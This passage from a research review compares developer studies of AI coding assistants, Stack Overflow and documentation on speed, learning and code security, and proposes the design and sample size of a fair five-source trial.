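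The tasks may also matter. To get OAuth working, a developer needs a particular series of library calls, and an assistant can supply most of them in one answer. The website required more ordinary programming, and the freelancers who worked on it already listed Python among their skills, so they may have had less to gain from an assistant.

Gemini may have made the work feel easier, even if it didn't save time. On a standard workload questionnaire, where higher scores mean more demanding work, people with working websites averaged 41 without AI, 40 with free Gemini and 33 with the paid version. A rough test of the difference between paid Gemini and no AI gives a p-value of about 0.05, before any correction for comparing three groups.

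### ChatGPT against Stack Overflow

The 2023 experiment *Which is a better programming assistant?* compared 23 students who could get help only from ChatGPT with 21 who could get help only from Stack Overflow. The ChatGPT group used an early version that couldn't search the web, and nobody graded the code for security.

Each student had an hour for one of six tasks. The researchers matched students to tasks by ability, then randomly assigned the students on each task to ChatGPT or Stack Overflow. Each pair of figures in the table lists ChatGPT first.

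| Task | Students | Average score out of 100 | Minutes until code first ran | Minutes until submission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm: matching text | 5 and 5 | 72 and 0 | 22 and 51 | 48 and 57 |
| Algorithm: finding sequences | 5 and 4 | 16 and 0 | 25 and 55 | 49 and 59 |
| Algorithm: counting primes | 3 and 3 | 28 and 15 | 16 and 31 | 59 and 48 |
| Library: reading text in images | 3 and 3 | 56 and 27 | 47 and 44 | 54 and 59 |
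| Debugging: rectangle program | 4 and 3 | 70 and 90 | Not given | Not given |
| Debugging: wine classifier | 3 and 3 | 62 and 78 | Not given | Not given |

ChatGPT's clearest advantage over Stack Overflow was getting a first version of an algorithm to run. All nine participants who used Stack Overflow for the first two algorithm tasks scored zero. The forum had few answers to puzzles like these, which was the participants' main complaint about it.

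The advantage was smaller by the time students submitted their work. ChatGPT users typically had running code early and then spent a long time getting it to pass a test. The paper reports that they were ahead at every stage of the algorithm tasks, but on the prime-counting task the Stack Overflow group submitted ten minutes earlier on average, because one person submitted after 25 minutes while almost everyone else used nearly the whole hour. The one-hour limit hides some of the difference between the groups, because the researchers recorded 60 minutes for code that never ran.

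The library and debugging results depend on very few people. On the library task, one Stack Overflow user had the highest score (82), while the other two in that group scored zero. On the rectangle program, one ChatGPT user scored zero and the other three averaged 93, slightly above the Stack Overflow group's 90. The groups did not clearly differ in how long they took to fix individual bugs.

Participants thought the forum was good at explaining specific error messages and providing useful links, so an assistant might save less time on a certificate error than on an algorithm puzzle. But the quickest forum answer to a certificate error may be to turn off certificate checking, and that answer would have received full marks in this experiment if the program ran.

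### METR's trials with experienced developers

The best-known evidence that AI can slow developers down comes from METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. According to the abstract quoted in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*, 16 developers completed 246 tasks in open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, METR randomly decided whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

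In a trial that ran from February to June 2025, developers took 19% longer to complete tasks with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39% longer). The trial covered their ordinary work and gave no separate result for security tasks.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. In its February update, METR (2026) estimates that the returning developers took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval 38% less to 9% more) and the new ones 4% less (15% less to 9% more). Both estimates suggest that AI saved time, but both intervals include a possible slowdown.

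METR considers even these estimates unreliable, mainly because developers didn't want to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed had withheld some tasks from the study to avoid doing them by hand. One described avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it. If developers withhold the tasks on which AI saves the most time, the estimates will understate how much time it saves. Some developers refused to take part, perhaps partly because METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour.

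Some developers also ran several AI agents at once or did other work while an agent was running, which made it hard to measure how long a single task took. METR thinks AI probably saved developers more time in early 2026 than a year earlier, but considers the trial very weak evidence of how much.

The first trial may have had a milder version of the same problem. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant describes holding back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI. They found it plausible that AI had slowed them down early in the trial, but much less plausible with the models available a few months later.

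Developers' impressions are a poor substitute for a trial. In the first trial, they overestimated AI's benefit by about 40 percentage points. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. On three questions about the value of their work, the median answers were lower, at 1.4 to 2 times the value without AI. METR suggests that people use AI for extra tasks that are quick but not very important, and doubts that even the value figures are accurate.

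Research on programming in general is no more consistent. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of AI-assisted programming, traces the often-quoted figure of 55% faster work to an experiment by GitHub's own researchers, in which 95 developers built a small web server. A later field experiment at three organisations found roughly half that effect. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (2026) reviewed 45 papers and reports and found no consistent answer on whether assistants make developers more productive. Results based on people's perceptions were more positive than objective measurements.

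Familiarity with the code may explain part of the disagreement. The developers in METR's study knew their projects well, whereas many people in the Copilot trial had to work out how to use OAuth. Security tasks are often more like those in the Copilot trial, because most developers rarely write a sign-in system or configure certificates.

### What developers learn when AI helps

Shen and Tamkin, working at the AI company Anthropic, tested whether people learn less about an unfamiliar library when an assistant helps them use it. Their 52 participants had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. Half could use an assistant based on GPT-4o. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two short tasks and then took a quiz without AI.

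The group with the assistant scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz (p = 0.01). Shen and Tamkin report this as 17%, although 4.15 out of 27 is about 15%. The gap was largest on debugging questions. Participants without AI had run into more errors while coding, and Shen and Tamkin think these participants learned more by fixing the errors themselves.

The assistant didn't save a statistically significant amount of time (p = 0.39), even though the library was new to everyone. Some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. The time limit may have hidden a small benefit, because everyone with AI finished the second task and four of the 26 people without it did not.

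Another possible reason is that well-chosen documentation removes some of the same obstacles as an assistant. In the final pilot study, the 20 participants worked significantly faster with AI, but many of those without it got stuck on Python syntax unrelated to Trio. Participants already had short explanations of Trio and examples of how to use it. The researchers added syntax hints for the main study, and the difference in time was no longer significant. The pilot was small, so chance may also have played a part.

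How people used the assistant seemed to matter a great deal. Shen and Tamkin watched the recordings and identified six patterns.

| Use of the assistant | People | Average minutes | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Repeatedly asked it to fix or check code | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 | 65% |
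| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 | 86% |

People who asked only about concepts took just two and a half minutes longer than those who had the assistant write everything, and scored much higher. But the groups were very small and participants chose their own approach, so those who asked about concepts may have been more eager to learn. Shen and Tamkin didn't test whether telling people to ask conceptual questions would improve their scores.

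The quiz came right after the tasks, so it measured immediate learning, not what people remembered weeks later. For longer-lasting effects, Shen and Tamkin cite two studies from outside software development. Wu and colleagues found that AI improved people's writing, but the improvement disappeared when they did later tasks alone. Wiles and colleagues found the same with non-technical consultants who had used AI for data science.

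None of this tests security knowledge, and the results may not carry over. A mistake in Trio often produces an error that the programmer has to understand, but a missing salt produces no error, so struggling without AI may teach a developer nothing about salts. In the Copilot trial, people without the assistant spent far longer on the OAuth task but left out the same safeguards. A certificate error is more likely to teach something because it draws attention to the security check, provided the developer finds out what the error means before getting rid of it.

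An assistant can also produce secure code without teaching the developer why it is secure. In the password-storage study, two students copied salted code from ChatGPT without knowing what a salt was. They would have had trouble spotting a missing salt in someone else's code.

Developers disagree about how AI affects their own security skills. In *My Code Is Less Secure with Gen AI*, Kudriavtseva, Hotak and Gadyatskaya (2025) asked 105 people in 2024 to rate their ability to write secure code with and without AI tools. Despite the paper's title, 56% gave the same rating for both, 24% rated themselves lower with AI, and 20% rated themselves higher.

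The most experienced developers were the most negative about AI. Of those with more than ten years' experience, 70% called themselves advanced without AI and 10% with it. Among students, the share was zero without AI and 23% with it. Both groups were small (the percentages fit ten developers and 17 students), and the survey didn't test anyone's code. Experienced developers may know more about the flaws in AI-written code, while students may overestimate how much the tools help them.

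### The time it takes to review the code

In the same survey, 61% of respondents said they spent less time writing code with AI, but 44% agreed that they spent more time on security reviews, while only 20% disagreed. In addition, 41% disagreed that the logic of AI-written code was easier to understand than that of their own code. Kudriavtseva and colleagues recruited partly through their own contacts, and about half of the respondents were not professional developers, so these percentages may not apply to software companies.

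The time to working code does not include this later work. No program in the Copilot trial was fully secure, so Copilot's 39-minute saving on the OAuth task measures only how much sooner participants had working but insecure code.

Reviewing the code wouldn't necessarily cancel the time saved, because code written without Copilot had much the same flaws. If finding and fixing them took an hour in either case, developers would need 83 minutes in total with Copilot and 122 without it. They would still save 39 minutes, but that would be a 32% reduction instead of 63%. The saving would disappear only if code written with Copilot took 39 minutes longer to review and fix.

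That could happen if developers don't understand the code they have accepted. Shen and Tamkin's AI group did worst on the debugging questions, which test a skthat reviewers need. *The Rise of AI-Native Software Engineering* (2026), another review of the research, also cites work that found a lot of hidden work in checking and editing AI suggestions. A senior colleague or a separate security team may do this work, in which case measuring only the developer's time would overstate how much time the company saves.

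An assistant can also increase the total amount of code to review when it helps more people finish a task, as Copilot did with the OAuth task. Neither the Copilot trial nor the Gemini trial measured how long it would take to make the code secure.

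## How should a fair comparison of the sources be designed?

No trial has yet limited each group to a single source and included a group using an AI assistant. Designing one would require combining methods from studies that each covered part of this comparison, and several of the design choices could change which source performs best.

### What each group may use

A source-only comparison and an added-tool comparison can produce different winners, and the added-tool result also depends on what the group without the assistant happened to read. But a source-only comparison disadvantages any source that works best in combination, such as the Android documentation, whose readers often understood the fix but had no code to copy. Including a group that can choose its sources freely shows how large this disadvantage is.

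Every source should contain a secure answer to every task. Acar and colleagues checked this before the Android experiment. Without the check, the forum might score low only because nobody had asked that question there. But the check also removes tasks that one source doesn't cover, and coverage is part of what makes a source useful. A team should therefore report how many tasks it rejected and which source lacked a secure answer to each.

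Because an assistant has no fixed pages to check, the nearest equivalent is to give it each task many times before the trial, in several wordings, and record how often its answer is secure. If only one in 60 answers is secure, few participants will see one.

Whether the assistant can search the web could determine whether its advice looks out of date. In the Gemini trial, three people told Jost and colleagues that its security suggestions were outdated, including one who got code for old versions of bcrypt. Four people, including one of those three, trusted Gemini partly because it gave references.

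Comparing two AI groups that use the same model, one with search and one without, would show how much of the benefit comes from the pages the assistant finds. Researchers should also record those pages, because an assistant that reads an old forum thread may do worse with search than without it.

### Whether to mention security

Security instructions had a large effect on developers in the password-storage studies, and they also affect coding agents, which are AI assistants that build whole programs on their own. In *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings*, Andročec (2026) had two agents, Claude Code (running Claude Opus 4.8) and Codex CLI (running GPT-5.5), build 100 web applications, each with and without a paragraph of security requirements. With the paragraph, scanners reported about a third fewer problems per application (95% confidence interval 29% to 40% fewer),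 and the reduction was about the same for both agents. Nobody checked whether an attacker could exploit the reported problems.

As a side effect, the paragraph roughly doubled the number of outside packages that the applications declared. It also often led the agents to add login systems to applications that had no users. Serious findings in the agents' own code fell by nearly half, but the extra packages added more serious known flaws than this reduction removed. A study would therefore report an improvement if it counted all findings, but a worsening if it counted only serious ones.

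Andročec's paragraph listed specific protections, such as bcrypt and parameterised queries (which prevent SQL injection). In a trial with developers, a list like that would give every group some of the answers, which would probably shrink the differences between the sources. Researchers can avoid this by asking for secure code in a single sentence, without explaining how to write it.

The instruction may also help some groups more than others. People with an assistant can paste it into their prompt, while people with documentation have to work out what to look up. The trial can detect this difference if it gives the instruction to a random half of each group, but not if everyone or nobody gets it.

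Researchers can also draw participants' attention to security by accident. The advertisement for the Copilot trial by Mousavi and colleagues mentioned security programming tasks, while the one for the Gemini trial described a study of programming behaviour. Asking participants how secure their first solution is will also make them think about security in the next task, so questions about confidence should wait until they have handed in all their code.

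### Which models and tasks

A trial with one model can't show whether its result applies to AI assistants in general. Testing several models would help, but each one needs its own group of developers. With a limited budget, it makes more sense to use one current model, record its exact version, and repeat the trial later with another.

Mousavi and colleagues reported using Copilot version 1.250.0 running on GPT-4o. Jost and colleagues identified their assistants only as the free and paid versions of Gemini, which makes their trial harder to repeat or compare with later ones.

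AI assistants can be updated during a study. Claude Code went through ten releases while Andročec was generating the applications, but Codex CLI stayed the same. Because Andročec built the two versions of each application back to back, both came from the same release in 196 of the 200 pairs. Trials with developers take longer, and Mousavi and colleagues recruited for nearly three months. If most of the documentation group took part in March and most of the AI group in May, the effect of a model update between the two could be mistaken for an effect of the source. Recruiting for every group throughout the trial prevents this.

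### Who takes part

Students are easier to recruit than professionals, and they may be good enough for ranking the sources. In *Lessons Learned in Five Years of Conducting Security Studies With Software Developers*, Naiakshina, Danilova and Smith (2022) compared their password-storage studies of students, freelancers and company developers. The company developers wrote the most secure code, but instructing participants to store passwords securely made a difference in all three groups. So a study of students may show which source is better but misrepresent how often professionals write secure code.

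The ranking of sources could depend on who takes part. In the Gemini trial, people with no security experience averaged 1.80 out of 5 without AI and 2.68 with paid Gemini, while those with security experience averaged 1.81 and 2.00. Recruiting only beginners might therefore have shown a clear benefit, and recruiting only experienced people might have shown almost none. Each subgroup had 19 to 31 people, and a rough test suggests that chance could explain the difference between the two benefits (p = 0.15).

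People may do better with a tool they know. Of the 159 participants in the Gemini trial, 101 commonly used the free version of ChatGPT, 57 used the free version of Gemini, and only eight used the paid version. A short practice session with the assigned source would make the comparison fairer.

Online trials also need to keep out people who can't program. Naiakshina and colleagues tested 16 screening questions on 249 people and recommended six. They later added time limits to make the screening quicker. Applicants can now get answers to these questions from an AI assistant, so researchers should probably test the questions again before relying on them.

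### Does announcing a study change what people do?

Developers who know they are in a study may be more careful than usual, or less careful because no real users are at risk. In the 2019 password-storage study, the researchers avoided this problem by posing as a company. Danilova, Naiakshina and colleagues (2020), in *Replication*, repeated that study but told freelancers it was research, and concluded that hiding the study had not had a large effect.

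The slides for their talk list secure code from 5 of 21 freelancers without the security instruction and 15 of 22 with it. The slides don't identify the study, but these counts differ from the 2019 results (4 of 21 and 13 of 21), so they presumably come from the announced one. If so, secure code was 5 or 6 percentage points more common when people knew they were in a study. With groups this small, the counts are compatible with a true difference anywhere from about 13 points less common to 24 points more common.

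The two studies differed in other ways. The researchers selected the freelancers in 2019, whereas freelancers applied to take part in the repeat study. The repeat also included the Spring framework, whose support for password storage could have made secure code more common. Danilova and colleagues describe their result as only one data point.

Still, it's useful evidence for anyone planning a trial that limits participants to a single source. Such a trial would be hard to disguise as an ordinary job, because a client might plausibly forbid AI, but few would tell a freelancer to use only Stack Overflow.

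### When people use the wrong source

Jost and colleagues assigned 60 people to work without AI, 67 to use free Gemini and 62 to use paid Gemini. They then removed 7, 14 and 9 people whose survey answers showed that they had used the wrong tools. In the Gemini groups, those removed included people who had used no AI. This left 53 people in each group.

Removing participants after assigning them to groups can bias the result, because those who break the rules probably differ from the rest of their group. Someone told not to use AI is probably most tempted to use it when stuck. In the free Gemini group, some of those removed may have been experts who didn't need help, while others may have switched to another assistant because Gemini's code didn't work.

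Suppose an AI assistant has no effect on code security, and 26 of the 60 people in each group write secure code (43%). Seven people in the group without AI get stuck and use an assistant anyway, but still write insecure code. If the researchers remove them, that group's rate rises to 26 out of 53 (49%), and the assistant appears to make code less secure.

The Gemini paper gives no security scores for the 30 people removed, so the direction of any bias is unknown. Jost and colleagues also relied on people to report what they had used. They saw no reason for anyone to lie, because everyone was paid, but their rule removed people for using the wrong tool only if they admitted it.

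The usual solution is to analyse people by the group they were randomly assigned to, whatever source they actually used. Statisticians call this intention-to-treat analysis. Someone assigned to documentation who secretly asks ChatGPT still counts in the documentation group, which keeps the groups comparable. The result measures the effect of giving developers a source and telling them to use it. If many people disobey, the groups end up using more similar sources, and the trial will usually underestimate the effect of using the assigned source.

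A further calculation can adjust for people not following the rules about which source to use. In the password-storage study by Yardim and colleagues, 28 of the 40 freelancers asked to use AI did so, compared with 18 of the 40 who weren't asked, a gap of 25 percentage points. If the first group had written secure code 5 points more often, dividing 5 by 0.25 would give an estimated effect of 20 points among people who used AI only because they were asked to. This assumes that the request affected their code only by changing whether they used AI. The division also makes the margin of error four times as large, so it's much better to have people follow the rules in the first place.

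Mousavi and colleagues controlled more firmly which tools participants used. Participants worked on remote computers with two copies of the code editor, one of which had Copilot switched off, and the researchers recorded their screens. The researchers still removed five of 49 people, but each person had done one task with Copilot and another without it, so every removal took one result from each condition. A new trial could also block all websites except the permitted ones, which would prevent casual cheating, although participants could still use a phone.

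People may also leave when they learn which group they are in. A pilot participant in the Gemini trial quit after being assigned to work without AI, and METR had trouble recruiting developers for the same reason. Jost and colleagues responded by not telling participants about the other groups until the end. Researchers could also assign people only after they agree to accept any group. Anyone who leaves after that should count as not having produced working code, and a second analysis should show how much this choice affects the result.

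### Grading without knowing the source

In both the Copilot and Gemini trials, two people independently reviewed every program. The Copilot reviewers' agreement score was 0.97, where 1 is complete agreement. However, reviewers who both expect AI-written code to be unsafe can agree and still be wrong. Neither paper mentions hiding from the reviewers which group each participant was in, and in the Copilot trial each participant's ID began with a letter for their group.

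Reviewers' expectations could affect their judgements. Mousavi and colleagues, for example, also graded the security of OAuth programs that needed only minor changes to work. A reviewer who knew which programs came from people with Copilot might be more generous to one group when deciding which changes were minor.

To hide the source of each program from the reviewers, someone outside the grading team can give each program a random number, remove the comments, apply the same automatic formatting to all the programs and mix the groups together. Some AI-written code may still be recognisable, so asking the reviewers to guess each program's source would show how well the blinding worked. Attack tests are a useful addition because the tester's expectations don't affect the result, such as whether a program accepts a forged certificate.

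### Comparing people and models under equal conditions

Egli and Balebako built their 2026 framework to compare code written by people, by models, and by people with a model's help. People and models get the same written exercise. The framework runs each program in an identical, isolated environment and checks its output against the correct answer. If the output is correct, the framework measures the code's complexity and scans it for security problems. It also saves the prompts, model settings and results so another team can repeat the comparison.

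In a test of the framework, five OpenAI models, from GPT-4o mini to GPT-5.1, each attempted 13 exercises 60 times. Of the 3,900 attempts, 3,832 (98%) produced code that the software could run, and 2,615 (67%) gave the correct answer. The OpenAI charges were about $10.

The most common failure was code that printed no answer, often because it expected a file or typed input that wasn't there. A person would probably have understood what the exercise required, or noticed the problem when they ran the program. The same wording can therefore set people and models different tasks. Egli and Balebako accept that models may need to be told explicitly to write code, but warn against adjusting the prompt so much that it favours the models.

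The choice of exercise predicted whether code was correct better than the choice of model did. This was partly because there were 13 exercises and only five models, but the exercise still mattered somewhat more after a rough adjustment for that difference. The result of a trial with only two or three tasks could easily depend on which tasks the researchers chose.

The scanner found too few security problems for firm conclusions. They tended to be specific to an exercise, with several models making the same mistake. The human-written code seemed to contain some of the same mistakes, but it wasn't a fair sample of what developers write. For some exercises the researchers used the only solution available online, and for others they picked about five from high-ranking programmers. All the human solutions worked, as expected given how they were chosen.

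The test therefore had no human participants, and nobody used a model's answer to write a program. The framework leaves out time, confidence and manual review, although Egli and Balebako note that researchers could add manual scores. It grades security only when code works, which can distort a comparison, as it did in the Android experiment. It also avoids tasks that need outside network services, so the HTTPS task would need a test server inside the isolated environment. The framework can't replace a trial of information sources, but its record-keeping and identical test conditions would be useful in one.

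### How many people a trial needs

A trial with too few people can miss a real difference between sources. Power is the chance that a study will detect a difference of a given size if it exists. Researchers usually aim for 80% power and set the significance level at 5%, which means a 5% chance of finding a difference when there is none.

In *SoK: I Have the (Developer) Power!*, Ortloff, Tiefenau and Smith (2023) reviewed 54 papers on developers and security and found that only five mentioned any power calculation. Of the 20 studies that reported enough detail to check, 11 had less than 80% power to detect even a large effect. According to a follow-up, *I Have the (Developer) Power!*, researchers in the field still don't regularly use power calculations to plan their sample sizes.

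For two groups of equal size, the number of results needed in each group is approximately:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates the researchers want to tell apart. The 7.85 comes from the 5% significance level and 80% power. Because the difference between the rates is squared, halving it roughly quadruples the number of results needed.

In the Android experiment, 51% of working solutions written with Stack Overflow were secure, compared with 86% of those written with documentation. Putting 0.51 and 0.86 into the formula gives 7.85 × 0.370 ÷ 0.1225, or about 24 working solutions per group. The documentation group produced 21, so the experiment was about the right size for a difference this large. But only 40% of attempts with documentation worked, so 24 working solutions would take about 60 attempts, or 15 people doing four tasks each.

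Detecting smaller differences requires far more people. After adjusting for experience and other factors, Jost and colleagues estimated that people without AI avoided 35.9% of the flaws they were graded on, compared with 46.2% for people with paid Gemini. For this difference, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.479 ÷ 0.0106, or about 355 graded items per group. Each person was graded on five flaws, so a study would need 71 people per group if each person's five results were independent.

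Five results from the same person may not be independent, because someone who avoids one flaw may be more likely to avoid the others. If the correlation between a person's results is 0.2, each group needs 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.2, or 1.8, times as many items as it would if the results were independent. That makes 639 items, or 128 people, per group.

| Difference to detect | Results needed per group | People needed per group |
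|---|---|---|
| 51% against 86% | 24 working solutions | Depends on how many solutions work |
| 36% against 46%, independent results | 355 graded items | 71 |
| 36% against 46%, correlation of 0.2 | 639 graded items | 128 |

The Gemini trial had 53 people per group, of whom only 41 to 50 wrote working code. Jost and colleagues' power calculation assumed a standardized difference of 0.25 among the three groups, but the published averages suggest it was about 0.18. Scores varied no more than they would if results on the five flaws were independent, so 71 people per group might have been enough for those flaws. For new tasks, it would be safer to assume some correlation between results.

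### A trial of five sources

To compare the sources directly, the trial below would randomly assign 500 developers to five groups of 100. A random half of each group would get a one-sentence security instruction.

| Group | What its members may use |
|---|---|
| Documentation | The official documentation for the language and libraries |
| Forum | Stack Overflow |
| AI without search | One assistant with web search switched off |
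| AI with search | The same model with web search switched on |
| Free choice | Any source, including any AI assistant |

Each participant would have up to an hour for each of four tasks, done in random order: connecting to a server whose certificate has the wrong name, storing passwords, letting users edit only their own profiles, and opening files from only one folder. The hour should give people using documentation a better chance than the 20 to 30 minutes in the Android experiment. Participants would know that they were in a programming study, but not that it was about security. They would work on remote computers that recorded their screens and blocked other sources.

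The main result would be the functional-and-secure rate. The researchers would analyse participants by assigned group and count unfinished tasks as failures. They would report insecure working code separately, because otherwise a source that led to unfinished tasks would look the same as one that led to dangerous programs. They would use the recordings to measure the time to the first working version and to the final one. Participants would rate the security of each program after submitting all four, so that the researchers could compare their confidence with the actual grades.

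To limit false alarms, the researchers would choose four main comparisons in advance, each between AI with search and one of the other groups. With a correction for four comparisons and an assumed correlation of 0.2 between one person's results on different tasks, the trial would need about 95 people per group to distinguish a rate of 35% from one of 50%, so 100 per group leaves a small margin. The trial could easily miss smaller differences. It would also be weak at detecting whether the instruction helps some sources more than others, since that takes about four times as many people for a difference of the same size.

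Comparing the two AI groups would help to explain the other comparisons. If the assistant matched the documentation only when it could search, the pages it found would probably explain much of its performance. If it did equally well without search, its training would be the more likely explanation. If the security instruction removed most of the differences between sources, the choice of source would matter less than telling developers what the code has to do.

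The trial would be expensive. Participants in the Gemini trial earned $60 for a task that took 144 minutes on average, or about $25 an hour. At that rate, four hours of work from 500 people would cost $50,000, and the graders would have up to 2,000 programs to review. Recruitment would also be difficult, since only 189 people completed the Gemini study after 2,138 invitations. A team with less money could drop the forum group or use fewer tasks, but with only 20 people in each group, the trial could detect only very large differences.

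### Nobody works with only one source

The strongest objection to this design is that developers rarely use AI alone. Only 1% of respondents did in Stack Overflow's February 2026 survey. Developers check an assistant's answer against the documentation, or search for an error message when its code fails. Removing the other sources prevents these checks, so the trial might exaggerate the dangers of an assistant that people normally use with some care.

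The free-choice group partly answers this because it does the same tasks under normal conditions. The single-source groups would help explain its results. In the Android experiment, for example, the free-choice group read mostly documentation. Without the single-source groups, the researchers might have attributed code from the forum to the documentation.

This doesn't fully answer the objection, because some combinations may work better than any single source. A developer might choose a method from security guidance and have an assistant write the code, as the highest-scoring student did in Yardim and colleagues' 2023 laboratory sessions. If the free-choice group did best, the next trial should assign people to combinations like that one. An employer who only wants to know whether to buy an assistant should run an added-tool trial instead.
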